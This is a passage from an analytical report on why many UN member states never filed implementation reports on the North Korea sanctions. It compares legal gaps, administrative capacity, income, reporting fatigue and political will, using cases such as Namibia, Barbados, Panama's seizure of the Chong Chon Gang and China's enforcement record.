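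Namibia reported after passing its act, which fits the idea that it had been waiting for a law, but other details count against it. Namibia took another three years to report, even though the Council's requests under the first three resolutions were already overdue when the act passed. It had also filed a report on the Iran sanctions by the end of 2011, well before the act existed. The claim of full implementation seems overstated, since Albright and colleagues rate Namibia's export legislation as deficient, in the same category as Guatemala's. The 2014 act seems to be mainly a sanctions law, with enabling provisions and penalties but apparently no licensing system for dual-use goods.

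Zambia passed an Anti-terrorism and Non-proliferation Act in 2018, which Atwood and colleagues judge to cover some of the measures in the 1718 Committee's reporting template. By October 2022 it had still sent no report, so the lack of a law cannot be the reason. Weak legislation need not prevent reporting either. The index puts both Zambia's and Sudan's export legislation in its lowest category, yet Sudan had reported on all eight resolutions. Zambia could have named its act, ticked the boxes that applied and left the rest of the checklist blank, which would have given the committee more information than Guatemala's five paragraphs did.

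## Weak customs services and small administrations

Zambia had a law it could have cited and still sent no report, so something other than missing legislation must have held it back. The usual explanation is a lack of capacity, but officials use that word for both enforcement and reporting. Enforcing sanctions takes people and equipment at ports, borders and banks, while reporting takes a few officials in the capital and a diplomat or two in New York. A government can have the capacity for one without the other. The United Arab Emirates seized the arms on the *ANL Australia* in 2009, yet in 2015 GAO named it among the states with reports missing.

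### Catching a shipment and writing a report

Suppose the machine tool from the earlier example reaches a port in a country whose law has every element. Customs officers can open only a small share of containers, so they use risk profiling, checking each declaration for warning signs such as a newly founded buyer, a roundabout route or a value too high for the weight. This requires electronic declarations and someone to keep the warning signs up to date. When an officer does open the container, the tool looks like many others. Whether it needs a license depends on how precisely it can position a cutting edge, often to within a few thousandths of a millimeter. The officer therefore needs the maker's specifications and an engineer who can interpret them. Without that help, the container will probably leave port even though the law is complete.

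Representatives of the 1718 Committee told GAO that some states may have weak customs and border patrol systems, or weak licensing structures, because these cost so much to run. They and US officials agreed that many states lacked the technical capacity to enforce the sanctions and to prepare reports. This is informed opinion, without a count or list of countries to support it. The representatives also thought some governments did not know everything the sanctions covered. Uganda, for example, had hired North Korea to train its police, and Ugandan officials said they had not realized this was forbidden.

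Aaron Arnold, a former member of the Panel of Experts, argues instead in *The Haves and Have Nots of Sanctions Implementation*, a commentary for the London security institute RUSI, that most states know the requirements and have the relevant laws, but that low-income states lack the data and tools to apply them. His examples come mainly from banking. Compliance software has cut costs for Western banks, while costs for banks in developing countries have risen. Only 20 percent of the financial institutions that RUSI surveyed said governments gave them enough information.

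Arnold cites figures from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. One of its recommendations requires countries to carry out the UN's financial sanctions on proliferation. Nearly 70 percent of high-income countries were compliant or largely compliant with it, against 10 percent of low-income countries. These ratings mainly assess laws and procedures, so they suggest that many poor countries lack the legal controls that Arnold thinks most states have. FATF rates effectiveness separately, and FATF (2025) found that only 16 percent of assessed countries were highly or substantially effective at applying these sanctions. Almost a third of UN members are high-income, so many rich countries must also fall short.

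A state can write an implementation report without scanners or engineers, but an official in the foreign ministry has to notice the request, ask customs, the central bank and the immigration service what they have done, get the text approved and send it to New York. *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025) describes where this kind of work breaks down under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which regulates trade in conventional weapons and involves much the same offices. Sometimes nobody is assigned the report, or the person responsible has competing deadlines. Officials change jobs and take their knowledge with them, ministries don't share their databases, and approval can be slow.

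Stohl and Bramlett conclude that a lack of resources and capacity is the underlying cause of many reporting problems. This is plausible, but they have little direct evidence from the states that never report. They sent those states a short questionnaire during 2024 and early 2025, and only two returned it, which is unsurprising because these governments don't answer the treaty's secretariat either.

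Writing the report need not take long. The Permanent Mission of Egypt to the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 11 September 2024* (2024) covers resolution 2397 in two pages. The Permanent Mission of Qatar to the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 13 December 2024* (2024) covers it in a short bulleted list that begins by stating that Qatar has no financial ties with North Korea.

### Income and fragility

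Atwood and colleagues used national income per person as a rough measure of capacity. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages and leaves out states that never filed a report.

| Income group | States | Never filed on North Korea | Reports sent | Resolutions covered, average of all states | Resolutions covered, average of filers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59 | 7 (12%) | 369 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
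| Upper-middle | 52 | 12 (23%) | 171 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Lower-middle | 53 | 26 (49%) | 112 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Low | 27 | 17 (63%) | 17 | 2.1 | 5.7 |

(The groups add up to 191 states and 669 reports. The missing state is probably Venezuela, which the World Bank does not classify and which sent its only report in 2016.)

The share of states that never filed a report rises steeply as income falls, but the last column varies little below the top income group. The ten low-income states that filed anything covered slightly more resolutions each than the middle-income filers did, and half of them covered seven or eight. They needed only 17 reports because nine of the ten combined several resolutions in one document. Poverty seems to make the first report much less likely, but once a government has someone who can write one, adding further resolutions takes little extra work.

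The second measure is the Fragile States Index, in which the Fund for Peace uses political, social and economic indicators to score countries' vulnerability to collapse. Of the 50 least fragile states, 48 had sent at least one report, compared with 22 of the 49 most fragile and 60 of the remaining 93 UN members.

Atwood and colleagues suggest that fragility may explain reporting better than income does. Their figures give little support for this, because the filing rate differs by 51 percentage points between the top and bottom groups on either measure. They also point to changes over time. Iraq sent all its North Korea reports from 2016 onward, as its fragility ranking improved, while Venezuela filed once in 2016 and then stopped as its ranking worsened. Two countries are weak evidence, and Iraq had already filed a combined report on all four Iran resolutions in 2011.

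A correlation this strong makes it very unlikely that the states that never file reports are a random selection. It doesn't show which capacity they lack, because countries with weak customs services usually have short-staffed foreign ministries too. It also doesn't show whether they are unable or unwilling to file, since a government short of money may have more urgent things to do.

Income is also correlated with other factors, above all membership of the European Union. Nearly all of the EU's 27 members are high-income, and all 27 have filed reports, helped by their common regulations. About a fifth of the other high-income states had never filed, close to the share among upper-middle-income states. High-income states therefore seem more likely to have filed than upper-middle-income states more because of EU membership than because of wealth.

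### Small islands that didn't file and fragile states that did

All seven high-income never-filers are small island states. Five are in the Caribbean (Barbados, the Bahamas, Trinidad and Tobago, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis), and the other two are Seychelles and Nauru. The ten never-filers in Oceania, which include Nauru, are also small island states, so such states account for at least 16 of the 62 never-filers. Income per person is a poor measure of their capacity because it doesn't show how many officials they have. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people but receives the same requests from the Security Council as Germany.

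Size explains these cases better than wealth does, but it isn't a full explanation. Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino each have fewer than 100,000 people, and all four have reported on North Korea at least once.

Barbados keeps up with some of its international reporting but not all of it. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) lists it among the states that have filed every annual report they owe under the Arms Trade Treaty. United Nations (2023) records show that it owed human rights reports to three treaty committees, one overdue since 1991 and the others since 2007 and 2011. The arms reports must state the year's imports and exports, so the government collects that information each year, and the overdue human rights reports are not clear evidence that its administration cannot keep up.

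Barbadian customs doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. The TFA Database's *Barbados* lists 77.3 percent of the country's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on customs procedures as in force by August 2025, with the rest due by the end of 2028. The agreement is mainly about moving goods faster, and the figures come from the government's own notifications, so they don't show whether an officer would recognize a controlled machine tool. But even if the customs service was weak, Barbados could have described it in a report.

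The Bahamas, whose first ATT annual report was due in 2016, filed none until 2025. Between March and August 2026, three small administrations sent eleven overdue reports: four from the Bahamas, five from Seychelles and two from Samoa, according to *Status of Reporting*, a presentation by an official at the treaty's secretariat (Nijs, 2026). They may have had help, and a report can be very short when a state has traded no arms, but the work was evidently manageable once somebody took it on.

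Some very fragile states have nevertheless reported. The Fragile States Index ranks Sudan as the seventh most fragile country and Eritrea as the eighteenth, yet both had reported on all eight North Korea resolutions by October 2022. So had Mozambique and Togo, which are also among the 50 most fragile. Sudan's government formed a national committee to prepare its report, according to a ministry statement carried in *Sudan*, an article from the Sudanese news outlet Dabanga.

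Eritrea seems able to answer the UN quickly. *Note verbale dated 1 July 2020* (Permanent Mission of Eritrea to the United Nations, 2020) replies to a letter that the chair of the Libya sanctions committee had sent 16 days earlier. Sudan and Eritrea had both been under UN arms embargoes, so their diplomats had more practice than most in dealing with sanctions committees.

A government can set up a drafting committee in weeks, but building a working customs service takes years and a lot of money. So Sudan's full set of reports is not evidence that it could stop a shipment, or that it wanted to. The Sudan Tribune quoted a UN panel report in which one member state alleged that Sudan had kept cooperating with North Korea after February 2017.

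### Reporting fatigue

In 2010 the Panel of Experts gave several possible reasons for late and missing reports, including too few resources, too little experience and time-consuming procedures between ministries. Atwood and colleagues add "reporting fatigue", the strain of answering more and more requests from different bodies.

The winter of 2017–18 was especially busy. The next table lists what a small state would have been asked for if, like Barbados, it belonged to the Arms Trade Treaty and the conventions on landmines and chemical weapons.

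| Subject of the report | Recipient | Due |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, resolution 2371 | 1718 Committee | November 2017 |
| North Korea, resolution 2375 | 1718 Committee | December 2017 |
| North Korea, resolution 2397 | 1718 Committee | March 2018 |
| Chemical weapons laws | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Requested February 2018 |
| Landmines | Mine Ban Convention | April 2018 |
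| Arms imports and exports | Arms Trade Treaty secretariat | May 2018 |
| Arms imports and exports | UN Register of Conventional Arms | May 2018 |
| Small arms controls | UN Programme of Action on small arms | 2018, then every two years |

That makes eight reports in little more than half a year, most of which would need answers from the same few officials. There were also human rights reports and requests under other sanctions regimes, such as the one on Libya. In 2019 the Council also asked for a midterm report on North Korean workers, which Kuwait submitted separately in its *Note verbale dated 5 April 2019* (Permanent Mission of Kuwait to the United Nations, 2019). Governments receive reminders as well. In March 2020 a committee of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention wrote to every party to encourage reporting.

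States can avoid some duplicate work by letting the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat forward their annual report to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and 41 of the 70 states that had reported by August 2026 did so. A report on North Korea has to be written separately, though a ministry could reuse much of what it had written about its export controls for another body.

Low response rates are common even for routine requests. In February 2018 the OPCW asked its 193 members for updates on their national laws. OPCW (2019) counted 130 replies, or 67 percent, almost the same as the share of states that have ever reported on North Korea. It also counted 155 members with implementing legislation, so at least 25 states with such laws did not reply.

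If reporting fatigue matters, filing should fall as requests accumulate. Filing did fall across the five North Korea resolutions of 2016 and 2017, but partly because the deadlines for the last reports had only recently passed when the committee counted them. Fatigue would better explain why some states filed a few reports and then stopped than why others never filed any.

The UN Programme of Action on small arms is a useful test of whether governments lacked the capacity to report, because it is not legally binding and covers nearly every country. By 2022, 53 of 54 African states had submitted at least one report under it, while only 24 had ever reported on North Korea. In the Americas the numbers were 31 and 20, and in Oceania nine and four. At least 29 African governments had therefore written a report on arms controls for the UN but none on the North Korea sanctions. Eighteen African states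 had sent only one to three small arms reports in about two decades, but lack of capacity can hardly explain why a government that wrote even one sent nothing on North Korea in 16 years.

### The Arms Trade Treaty in 2025

Members of the Arms Trade Treaty have only a moderately better reporting record than UN members as a whole, even though they chose to join the treaty and its reporting duties are binding.

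Each party owes an initial report on its laws and control system, which is the closest equivalent to a sanctions implementation report. By August 2025, 93 of the 113 parties that owed one (82 percent) had filed it (Nijs 2025, *Status of Reporting*). The comparable figure for reports on the North Korea sanctions was 68 percent in October 2022. The annual report on arms imports and exports is harder because officials have to gather new data every year. Only 50 of the 113 parties that owed one in 2025 met the June deadline, and 72 had filed by early October. Twenty-three parties (20 percent) had never filed an annual report, and 12 of those were African.

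Small and poor states again reported less often. Stohl and Bramlett found that 26 of the 41 parties with no 2025 report were small island states or belonged to the UN's category of least developed countries. Sorting the filers by the same UN lists shows that about 37 percent of such parties had reported, compared with 79 percent of the rest. The other parties that had not filed by October included Austria, France and Hungary, whose governments plainly have enough staff to do so.

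The annual reporting rate under the Arms Trade Treaty fell from 87 percent of the reports due for 2015 to 69 percent for 2023. The latest figure is 61 percent, or 70 of 115 parties by late August 2026, though late reports will raise it. Much of the decline comes from states that joined later and report less, rather than from fatigue among the original reporters. Of the 53 states that reported for 2015, 49 also reported for 2023. According to a 2026 treaty working group document, the 61 parties that owed the first reports had a reporting rate of 83 percent for 2024.

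Some states report to one body but not to another. Togo and Mozambique have never filed an annual report under the Arms Trade Treaty, but both submitted reports covering all eight North Korea resolutions. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda are up to date with their treaty reports but had submitted nothing on North Korea by October 2022. A staff shortage may limit how many reports these four governments can write, but it does not explain which ones they choose to write.

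## States that saw no reason to file

A government that could write an implementation report may still not want to. Some governments think sanctions on a distant country don't concern them, and others have more urgent problems. Some buy weapons or services from the sanctioned country and would rather not draw attention to it. A few reject the sanctions themselves. The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea (2016) listed lack of political will and low priority among the reasons for poor implementation, along with inadequate laws and poor understanding of the resolutions. It didn't say how common each reason was, and it was explaining poor implementation in general rather than missing reports.

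### A distant country's weapons program

Representatives of the 1718 Committee told GAO that states far from North Korea, or without diplomatic or trade relations with it, may not see the need to implement the sanctions. Atwood and colleagues similarly suggest that small island states in Oceania report so little because they have had very few dealings with North Korea. The filing record partly supports this explanation. By October 2022, the seven countries closest to North Korea had all reported on all eight resolutions. Of the thirteen next-closest countries, only two had reported on seven or more, and three had never filed.

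Countries with major ports also reported more than the average for their region. African states with one of the world's 98 largest ports had reported on an average of 5.7 resolutions, compared with 2.3 for Africa as a whole. In the Americas, the averages were 6.5 and 3.1. A country that handles millions of containers has more reason to expect a North Korean shipment among them, though it probably also has more trade officials to prepare reports.

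Distance can't fully explain the missing reports, because all 43 European states have filed and Colombia and El Salvador have reported on every resolution. A state without ties to North Korea also has the easiest report to write. Several governments stated that they had no contact with the country and added little else.

Some governments may also be wrong to think that the sanctions don't concern them. The UN Panel of Experts found that Ocean Maritime Management, the sanctioned company behind the *Chong Chon Gang*, kept operating by using foreign-flagged ships and re-registering vessels under new names and companies. The Bahamas, Barbados, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all register ships for foreign owners, and none had filed by October 2022. A country that registers such ships may be responsible for one that carries North Korean cargo, even if it has no trade with North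 Korea itself.

### Other problems come first

A government may accept that the sanctions matter and still assign its few officials to other work. Atwood and colleagues mention civil unrest, weak economies, famine and corruption as problems that make these reports a lower priority in many African countries. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation* (2024) similarly reports that most countries now understand what that resolution, on weapons of mass destruction and terrorists, requires, but that whether they act depends on whether they are willing to put the expense ahead of other national needs and whether they can get help.

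African states' much better record of reporting on small arms fits this explanation, since smuggled rifles do far more harm in most African countries than North Korean missiles do. Atwood and colleagues suggest that the same concern may explain why African states reported most often on resolution 2270, which extended the arms embargo to small arms. Their suggestion is less convincing, because resolution 2270 also had the most reports, or tied for the most, in Asia and the Americas.

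The clearest sign that reporting was a low priority is that some Security Council members did not report. In the year to February 2016, the UN Panel of Experts sent reminders to 93 states, including seven of the Council's ten elected members for 2015. According to Security Council Report's *March 2016 Monthly Forecast* (2016), several Council members had still not sent the reports that resolution 2094 required by June 2013. Their diplomats were helping to oversee other countries' reports through the 1718 Committee, so they must have known about the request, and they had easier access to advice than any other government.

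### Old military ties in Africa

North Korea supported African liberation movements from the 1960s to the 1980s, and many African governments came to depend on its cheap weapons. Atwood and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation analysis of the Panel's reports from 2010 to 2021, which found 150 entities linked to North Korea active in 38 of Africa's 54 countries. A government still doing business with North Korea would have had a reason not to report how it was carrying out the sanctions.

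Namibia is the best example. The UN Panel of Experts asked it about a munitions factory that a North Korean company had built near Windhoek. Namibia replied that the contract had run from 2002 to 2005, before the sanctions. It confirmed that Mansudae, a North Korean construction group, had worked on its military academy and was still building its defense ministry's headquarters, but denied knowing of any link between Mansudae and a sanctioned arms dealer. Satellite images showed construction continuing at the military base containing the factory in September 2014, and in August 2015 the Panel confirmed that North Koreans were working at another base. The Panel considers building such facilities a prohibited service.

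During this investigation, Namibia had not yet filed an implementation report on North Korea. It had already reported on Iran and passed its sanctions law, so neither a missing law nor an inability to write reports explains the delay. The building contracts would have been awkward to describe. Namibia filed its first report in 2017, perhaps because the Panel's questions had brought the subject to officials' attention.

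But other governments with such ties filed too. The Panel obtained a 2010 letter in which the head of Green Pine, a North Korean arms company that the UN later sanctioned, invited an Eritrean official to Pyongyang to start "substantial co-operation". A UN member state told the Panel that Green Pine had posted a representative to Eritrea in 2011. Eritrea denied dealing with anyone in violation of the sanctions, and by October 2022 it had reported on all eight resolutions. Sudan had also reported on all eight, despite the allegation that it kept cooperating with North Korea.

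It is hard to say how often such ties kept African governments silent. Only 24 African states had filed, so at least 14 of the 38 where RAND found North Korean entities had not, but that overlap would be large even if having such entities and not filing were unrelated. In Asia, 85 percent of states had filed, although RAND placed 65 percent of the more than 540 entities involved in evading the sanctions there. A government with something to hide can send a report as vague as Guatemala's instead of staying silent.

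The financial motive may be stronger for countries that sell controlled goods than for those that buy North Korean services. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, a study of trade in dual-use goods, argues that complying with export controls requires a willingness to lose export markets as well as the capacity to run the controls. Filing an implementation report does not itself reduce a state's sales, but a detailed report would show other governments which sales the state had promised to stop.

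### What Uganda said it didn't know

The Ugandan officials had an obvious reason to say they hadn't known that the sanctions banned their police-training contract with North Korea. Their explanation is also third-hand, since GAO heard it from an official at the US mission to the UN.

The claim may still have been true, because the resolutions then in force banned training and assistance related to arms, and an official could have read that as not covering ordinary police work. In March 2016 the Council clarified in resolution 2270 that the ban covered police training, which suggests that Uganda was not the only government in doubt.

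If the officials really didn't know, Uganda was neither unable nor unwilling to comply. To write a proper implementation report, somebody has to ask each ministry about each of the banned services, which might have revealed the police contract. By October 2022 Uganda had sent five reports, more than any other low-income country.

### Rejecting the measure

Some governments reject a measure outright, as China and Russia have done with the Iran sanctions restored in September 2025. North Korea has never filed a report on the sanctions against it. Iran and Syria had not reported by 2010, and they may have had a practical reason as well as a political one, because the Panel suspected them of receiving North Korean weapons technology.

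Resolution 1540 shows that objections of principle may have little effect on reporting. A presentation published by CSIS, a research center in Washington, describes a view that the resolution was a way to keep denying technology to developing countries, to the advantage of the industrialized North. The Stanley Center's *Southern Flows* also describes a perception that the resolution lacks legitimacy, though it finds the widespread lack of capacity more distressing. Yet far more countries have reported on resolution 1540 than on the North Korea sanctions.

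To win over critics, the 1540 Committee presented itself as a partner in dialogue rather than a sanctions committee, and it avoided investigations. That may have made reporting more acceptable. But in *Building a Universal Counter-Proliferation Regime*, which draws on 52 interviews, Shirazyan concluded that the committee's efforts to build legitimacy had limited its ability to manage how states carried out the resolution.

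It is therefore unlikely that many of the 62 states that never filed on North Korea were rejecting the sanctions. A government that objects on principle usually wants others to know, and they can't infer its objection from a missing report alone.

### Silence about Iran in 2015

The best evidence that capable governments sometimes choose not to report comes from the nuclear talks with Iran. An interim deal between Iran and six powers took effect in January 2014, and negotiators agreed on the outline of a final one in April 2015. The UN sanctions remained in force throughout. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2015), which the Security Council published in June 2015, called the overall lack of reporting "a distinctive feature" of the period since June 2014.

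No state had formally reported a violation, although the media had carried numerous accounts of Iranian arms transfers. The travel ban was an even clearer case. In 2007, the Council had banned Qassem Soleimani, commander of Iran's Qods Force, from traveling abroad. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran Sanctions & Interim Deal* noted that he had often been photographed in Iraq and elsewhere in the region, yet no government reported a breach. According to the United Nations, the committee's chair said it had received no reports of new incidents between 24 March and 22 June.

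The Panel suggested that Iran may have reduced its prohibited activities, or that states may have held back to avoid affecting the negotiations. *UN Report*, Yoon's article for Bloomberg, quotes the Panel on the possibility of "a political decision by some member states". Both explanations are plausible, but for different sanctions. The Panel itself found no new cases of prohibited nuclear procurement, so there may have been nothing to report. That can't explain the silence about Soleimani. Some of the governments best placed to detect violations were also taking part in the negotiations.

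Violations came up again after the final agreement in July 2015. Security Council Report's *December 2015 Monthly Forecast* (2015) listed the response to reported violations, including a missile launch, as an immediate issue for the Council. This fits the idea that governments had been holding back, but there was also more to report by December, since the Panel had seen no new type of medium-range missile launched during the talks.

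These missing documents were incident reports, not implementation reports, so a government could have said nothing about Soleimani even if it had fully described its sanctions laws years earlier. The count of states without an implementation report on Iran dates from the end of 2011, two years before the interim deal took effect, so the talks cannot explain why those reports were missing.

### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

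Carisch and Rickard-Martin, two sanctions specialists whom Atwood and colleagues quote, warn that capacity and political will are so closely connected that it is often hard to tell which is missing. One reason is that governments create much of their own capacity. A foreign ministry that cares about sanctions appoints someone to follow them, and after a few years that person can write a report quickly. A ministry that has appointed nobody because it doesn't care about sanctions can truthfully say that it lacks the staff to report.

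38 North's *The 2016 UN Panel of Experts Report* (2016) pointed out that some governments still had wholly inadequate procedures for detecting and reporting violations, even though states had had a decade to understand their obligations. After ten years, a lack of capacity is partly the result of governments' decisions about what to fund.

Low capacity also makes mild reluctance matter more. If a report takes a large ministry an afternoon and a small one three weeks, the large one may file and the small one may not, even if their governments are equally indifferent. An observer who sees only the missing report will probably blame either the small state's poverty or its indifference, although both were necessary to produce the result.

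Statistical studies try to separate the effects of resources and interest by comparing many countries. If states with similar resources but different interests behave differently, interest must matter. *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a George Mason University dissertation, applied this method to all UN members from 2006 to 2015. It built a database of how far each state had carried out resolution 1540, then tested two theories with regressions that followed states over time. In the "managerial" theory, states fall short because the rules are unclear, they lack the means or they need more time. In the "enforcement" theory, they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying, including outside pressure and their own security.

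The results supported both theories. States with greater economic capacity and more foreign aid had carried out more of the resolution, but so had states with stronger security interests or political will, and states that had relevant industries or served as transit hubs. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, also tended to implement the resolution better, which is further reason to doubt that objections from developing countries stopped many of them from complying.

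Conroy (2017), in *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, tested whether respect for the rule of law, political competition and the behavior of neighboring states predict compliance with resolution 1540 and with nonproliferation rules more broadly. The rule of law and regional compliance were both strongly associated with a country's compliance, but the predictions were often wrong for individual countries. Argentina and South Africa did much better than predicted, and Malaysia did worse, even though it had passed an export-control act in 2010.

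The two explanations are also hard to separate using Conroy's main variable, the rule of law. A country that scores high on it is likely to have both competent officials and a habit of keeping its legal commitments, so the score could reflect either. The effect of neighbors is ambiguous too, since governments in a region may share advisers, copy one another's laws or press those that lag behind.

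Both studies measure implementation of resolution 1540. Much of what outsiders know about implementation comes from states' own reports, so a country that doesn't report can look as though it has no implementing law. The regressions are good evidence that capacity and interest both matter across the UN membership, but they can't show which one Zambia or Barbados lacked.

### What an observer could check

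The easiest way to start working out why a particular state didn't file is to look at its other reports. Nearly all the states that never filed have reported on resolution 1540, so they have managed to write something similar at least once. The comparison is most useful when the subject, the ministry and the years are the same. Bangladesh and Libya both reported on Iran but not on North Korea, although the two reports would have covered much the same laws. Libya's civil war from 2011 could explain why it didn't report on North Korea later, but not why it had reported only on Iran before the war.

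According to GAO, the UN Panel of Experts said in its 2015 final report that it had sent 95 reminder letters, which also offered help. At most a handful of the recipients seem to have filed for the first time in the months that followed, since GAO counted 94 states without any report in April 2015 and the Panel counted 90 in early 2016. States that didn't reply may have had no staff to handle the letter. Namibia, however, answered the Panel's questions about military construction while it still had no implementation report on file, so it is hard to believe that it had nobody to write one.

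(The Panel also sent 748 requests for information in the year to February 2016 and received 215 responses. Many of these requests went to companies, individuals and international organizations, so the figures don't give a response rate for governments.)

The most informative test is whether a state files after receiving help. A member of the 1718 Committee told GAO that the Committee had listed 25 to 30 states where outreach would be most likely to produce reports. If those states later filed much more often than similar states that weren't on the list, that would suggest they had lacked help or attention. The number of states that had never filed fell after 2015, but the Council also adopted five more resolutions with reporting requests, so the fall can't be attributed to outreach. US officials could not tell GAO how much of their own assistance had gone toward helping states write reports.

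If a government files a report after a visit from UN officials, it may be because the visit taught its staff how to file, or because the attention embarrassed a minister into asking for the report. An adviser could reduce this ambiguity by drafting the report with local officials, so that the government only had to check, sign and send it. If the ministry still hadn't sent the draft after a year, lack of staff would no longer be a believable excuse.

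## Filing a report and enforcing sanctions are different things

If an adviser drafts a ministry's report and gets it signed, the state has finally filed, but nothing changes at its ports. Reporting means sending a sanctions committee a written account. Implementation means passing the laws and setting up the procedures that the account should describe. Enforcement means using those laws in a particular case, such as by holding a container, freezing a bank account or prosecuting a trader. For example, if someone tries to move a machine tool to North Korea through another country's port, implementation is the rule that the freight forwarder needs a license, and enforcement is the customs officer's refusal to release the container without one.

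UN documents often use "implementation" for both laws and enforcement. The UN Panel of Experts' midterm report, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017), criticizes poor implementation and lax enforcement in the same paragraph and seems to use the two terms to mean much the same thing. The difference matters because a state can do one without the other. Zambia had a law but sent no report, while other states have reported on every resolution but let banned cargoes through.

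### States in each combination

GAO listed which states had filed reports by April 2015 on the three North Korea resolutions that then called for them. The table compares that record with what some states did in particular cases.

| Filing record, April 2015 | Acted against a violation | Took part in a violation or failed to stop one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on all three resolutions | Singapore prosecuted a company that had paid for an arms ship's canal passage | China had far more evasion activity than any other Asian country |
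| At least one report missing | Panama seized the arms on that ship; the United Arab Emirates seized arms from the *ANL Australia* | Cuba sent the arms that Panama seized; Uganda hired North Korea to train its police |

The United Arab Emirates made its seizure about a month after resolution 1874 set out how states should deal with suspect cargo. Nearly six years later, the country had still not filed a report on that resolution.

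Every state in the middle column had filed at least one report. States that never file may rarely stop cargoes, or they may stop them without telling the UN. Syria, which had filed nothing by April 2015, belongs in the bottom-right cell. In 2017 the UN Panel of Experts was investigating North Koreans in Syria who were acting for sanctioned organizations.

One case doesn't show how well a country enforces sanctions in general, and some states have both enforced them and failed to. Singapore took Chinpo Shipping to court for sending $72,016.76 to a shipping agent at the Panama Canal, according to a press account reproduced in North Korean Economy Watch's *Cuba*. But nobody had stopped the money from leaving Singapore, and the ship's operator had used other intermediaries there too.

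### Panama and the *Chong Chon Gang*

Panama's first report was a month late and fills less than a page. In the report, *Note verbale dated 14 December 2006 from the Permanent Mission of Panama* (2006), the government said that it had reviewed its laws and already had the tools to inspect cargo passing through its territory to or from North Korea. It said the customs directorate had the power to inspect suspect cargo, and it described a risk analysis group made up of four security and maritime bodies, including the Panama Canal Authority.

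On 10 July 2013 Panama used its power to inspect. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013), it diverted the *Chong Chon Gang* to the port of Manzanillo to search it for drugs. Under a cargo of sugar, inspectors found two MiG aircraft, 15 MiG engines, parts for surface-to-air missiles, and ammunition. Cuba's foreign ministry said these were obsolete Soviet-made weapons going to North Korea for repair, the Arms Control Association reported. The Panel of Experts concluded that the shipment was still illegal, because the resolutions ban the indirect supply of arms to North Korea and bar North Korea from providing weapons maintenance. It was the largest arms cargo any state had seized under the sanctions until then.

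The officers were looking for drugs, so the search is weak evidence that Panama was watching for North Korean arms. Panama's conduct afterward is better evidence, because it kept the cargo, promptly notified the 1718 Committee and cooperated with the Panel's investigation.

In the United Nations' *Note to Correspondents on DPRK ship in Panama*, the Secretary-General commended Panama for acting "in full conformity with its obligations". Panama's report on resolution 2094 had been due about a month before the search of the ship, and GAO found that it was still missing in April 2015. The Secretary-General may still have been right about Panama's obligations, because the resolution only called upon states to report and did not require them to.

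By April 2015 Cuba, Panama and Uganda had each filed reports on North Korea under resolutions 1718 and 1874 but not under 2094. Their identical records don't show which of them had seized the arms, which had shipped them and which had hired North Korean police trainers. Cuba also reported on time on Iran. Its report on resolution 1737, *Note verbale dated 2007/02/21 from the Permanent Mission of Cuba* (Permanent Mission of Cuba to the United Nations, 2007), is dated the day it was due, a deadline that most UN members missed.

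### China's complete record

China has sent ten reports covering all eight North Korea resolutions. Atwood and colleagues describe them as often detailed, with an account of the steps China has taken, which makes them much better than most reports.

The same study summarizes RAND's *North Korean Sanctions Evasion Techniques*, which analyzed Panel reports from 2010 to 2021 and found evasion in 31 of Asia's 48 countries, with far more activity in China than in any other. (Atwood and colleagues also give the 65 percent for Asia as a share of the entities involved, but it is almost certainly the share of countries, since 31 is 65 percent of 48.) A newer RAND study, *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025), found evasion in close to 140 countries. China and Russia together accounted for just over half of the activities the UN detected between 2010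 and 2022. Russia has also reported on all eight resolutions.

These counts don't measure how hard a government tries to enforce sanctions. China borders North Korea and accounted for almost two-thirds of its trade, according to GAO in 2015, so it would have many cases even with average enforcement. RUSI's *How Countries Continue to Underestimate Their Risk Exposure to North Korea* connects just over 30 percent of the people, companies and events in the Panel's investigations to China, well below its share of the trade. But the Panel could count only what it detected, and it depended on governments for much of its information.

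The coal trade is stronger evidence against China, because coal ships are large and easy to see. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Keeps Evading UN Sanctions* reports the Panel's finding that North Korea exported 2.5 million tons of coal through Chinese territorial waters in the first nine months of 2020, in at least 400 shipments. Korea Economic Institute's *North Korean Sanctions Evasion* cites a former American official who described 555 occasions that year when US vessels saw ships carrying banned goods, mostly coal, from North Korea to China. It is hard to blame this on a lack of patrol boats or trained officers.

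China had shown earlier that it could cut off this trade. When it suspended coal imports from North Korea in February 2017, North Korea began sending coal to Malaysia and Vietnam instead, according to the UN Panel of Experts. China's enforcement therefore seems to have depended largely on what its government wanted at the time. Citing earlier research, Atwood and colleagues write that the European Union treats UN sanctions as a minimum to build on, while China and Russia treat them as the most that other countries may ask for. A government that takes the second view can report truthfully on its regulations and still make little effort to catch smugglers.

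### What the filed reports say

Many reports to the 1718 Committee contain much less information than China's. Atwood and colleagues found the same stock statements in report after report. A government says that it has taken every measure the resolutions require, asked each department to apply the provisions within its own field, or passed the text on to the competent authorities. Such statements show that an official has received the resolution, but not whether the country has a licensing office.

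Reports that go further are often incomplete in other ways. Some cite a law without explaining which sanctions it carries out. Others describe a measure but give no legal basis, or announce a special body to oversee the sanctions and say almost nothing about its work. The Panel noticed some improvement by 2017, when a few governments described specific steps, such as cutting the staff of North Korean embassies or allowing each embassy only one bank account.

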